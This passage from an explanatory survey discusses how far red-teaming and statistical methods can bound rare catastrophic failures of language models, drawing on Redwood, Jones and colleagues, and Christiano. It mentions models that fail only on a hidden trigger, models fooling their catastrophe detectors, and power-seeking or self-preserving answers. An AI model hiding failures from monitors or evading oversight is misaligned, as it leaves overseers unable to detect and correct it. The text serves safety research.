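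Redwood's final classifier resisted most attacks written for earlier versions, so training had made some difference. But attacks written for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

None of these tests would reveal a failure that every adversary misses. For example, a target that steals only after seeing a bank's digital signature would look robust in all four rows.

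Even a low success rate shows that the model can fail, unless the judge was wrong about every success. For example, a few of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded. The developer then needs to know how often such failures will occur in use.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares two ways to estimate the chance of an output that random sampling would almost never produce. Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the output, then weights each one by how likely it is to arise naturally. Activation extrapolation uses the network's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach values that produce the output. It can give an estimate even if nobody has found an input that causes the output.

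One version of activation extrapolation splits each input's activations into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the output even though no original input did. The method assumes the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that they often aren't, so the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

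Importance sampling has a more dangerous weakness, which is that it often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero. A developer could easily mistake this failed search for evidence of safety. The same paper therefore proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. When the penalty for underestimating is heavy, the method that tends to overestimate can score better than a less biased one, which would suit a developer who fears a catastrophe more than a false alarm.

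These experiments used small networks and formally specified inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied full-sized chatbots. It measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if every sampled reply was harmless. A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each give a 63% chance of at least one failure, although no single query looks dangerous.

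To forecast the riskiest queries in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues fit a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is about 1 in 460, and for the riskiest in 100,000 it is about 1 in 60.

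Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only on multiple-choice questions.

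The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the tests, and they assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. There is also no rising trend to extrapolate if the failure depends on a hidden trigger that no test query contains.

Later methods try to get more from each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often. The researchers sample replies from the unsafe version, then weight each one by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe version. If 30% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those, the original's failure rate on that query is about three in a million.

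*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* also estimates rare behaviour in a given scenario. It cautions that a scaling law fitted across many prompts may mostly reflect differences between the prompts rather than variation in one model's replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates, without access to model internals, how often 12 models, including two frontier models, would consume extreme amounts of resources. It points out that simulating deployment, as OpenAI does, becomes less informative as events get rarer.

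All of these methods need a reliable way to recognise the failure. ARC's post *Competing with sampling* warns that a model smarter than its catastrophe detector could fool the detector into scoring a catastrophic output as safe. An estimate based on those scores would then be too low, even if the mathematics were sound. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that examining a model's internals is more promising than studying only its behaviour.

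### Meeting the standard without knowing it

Developers may be unable to show that an adversary has found every failure, even when it has. A reader of Christiano's 2018 argument raised this objection, saying it was plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find every way a model might fail, but very hard to do so "knowably", with a strong argument that no failure remained.

Suppose an adversary's true detection rate is 0.99, but the developers' evidence supports a rate of only 0.3. If the risk was 20% before the test, a clean result lowers it to about 0.25%, but the developers can't justify a figure below about 15%. Making the adversary more capable may raise its true detection rate without giving the developers better evidence of that rate.

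The reader had similar doubts about Christiano's other methods. Formal verification needs a precise statement of what counts as bad behaviour, which nobody knows how to write. Tools for reading a model's internals may reveal many failures, but there is no guarantee that they reveal all of them in a form people understand. The reader still supported research on all three methods, because each seems likely to remove some failures.

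Christiano's best answer is probably to narrow the search. He expects a malign failure to use abilities that the target exercises during training, so developers might be able to look for its causes in the target's behaviour on training data instead of considering every possible input. This would limit the search and give them a reason to think it was complete. Christiano calls the argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong, and it still requires tools that can detect the cause.

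When failures do limited damage, developers can learn after release about some of the ones the adversary missed. If an adversary finds 90 ways to make a model leak data, and users report ten more after release, the adversary's detection rate for leaks was at most about 90%. Developers can use that figure when they test the next model. They cannot safely learn the detection rate for catastrophic failures this way, because the harm from the first one they missed might be irreversible.
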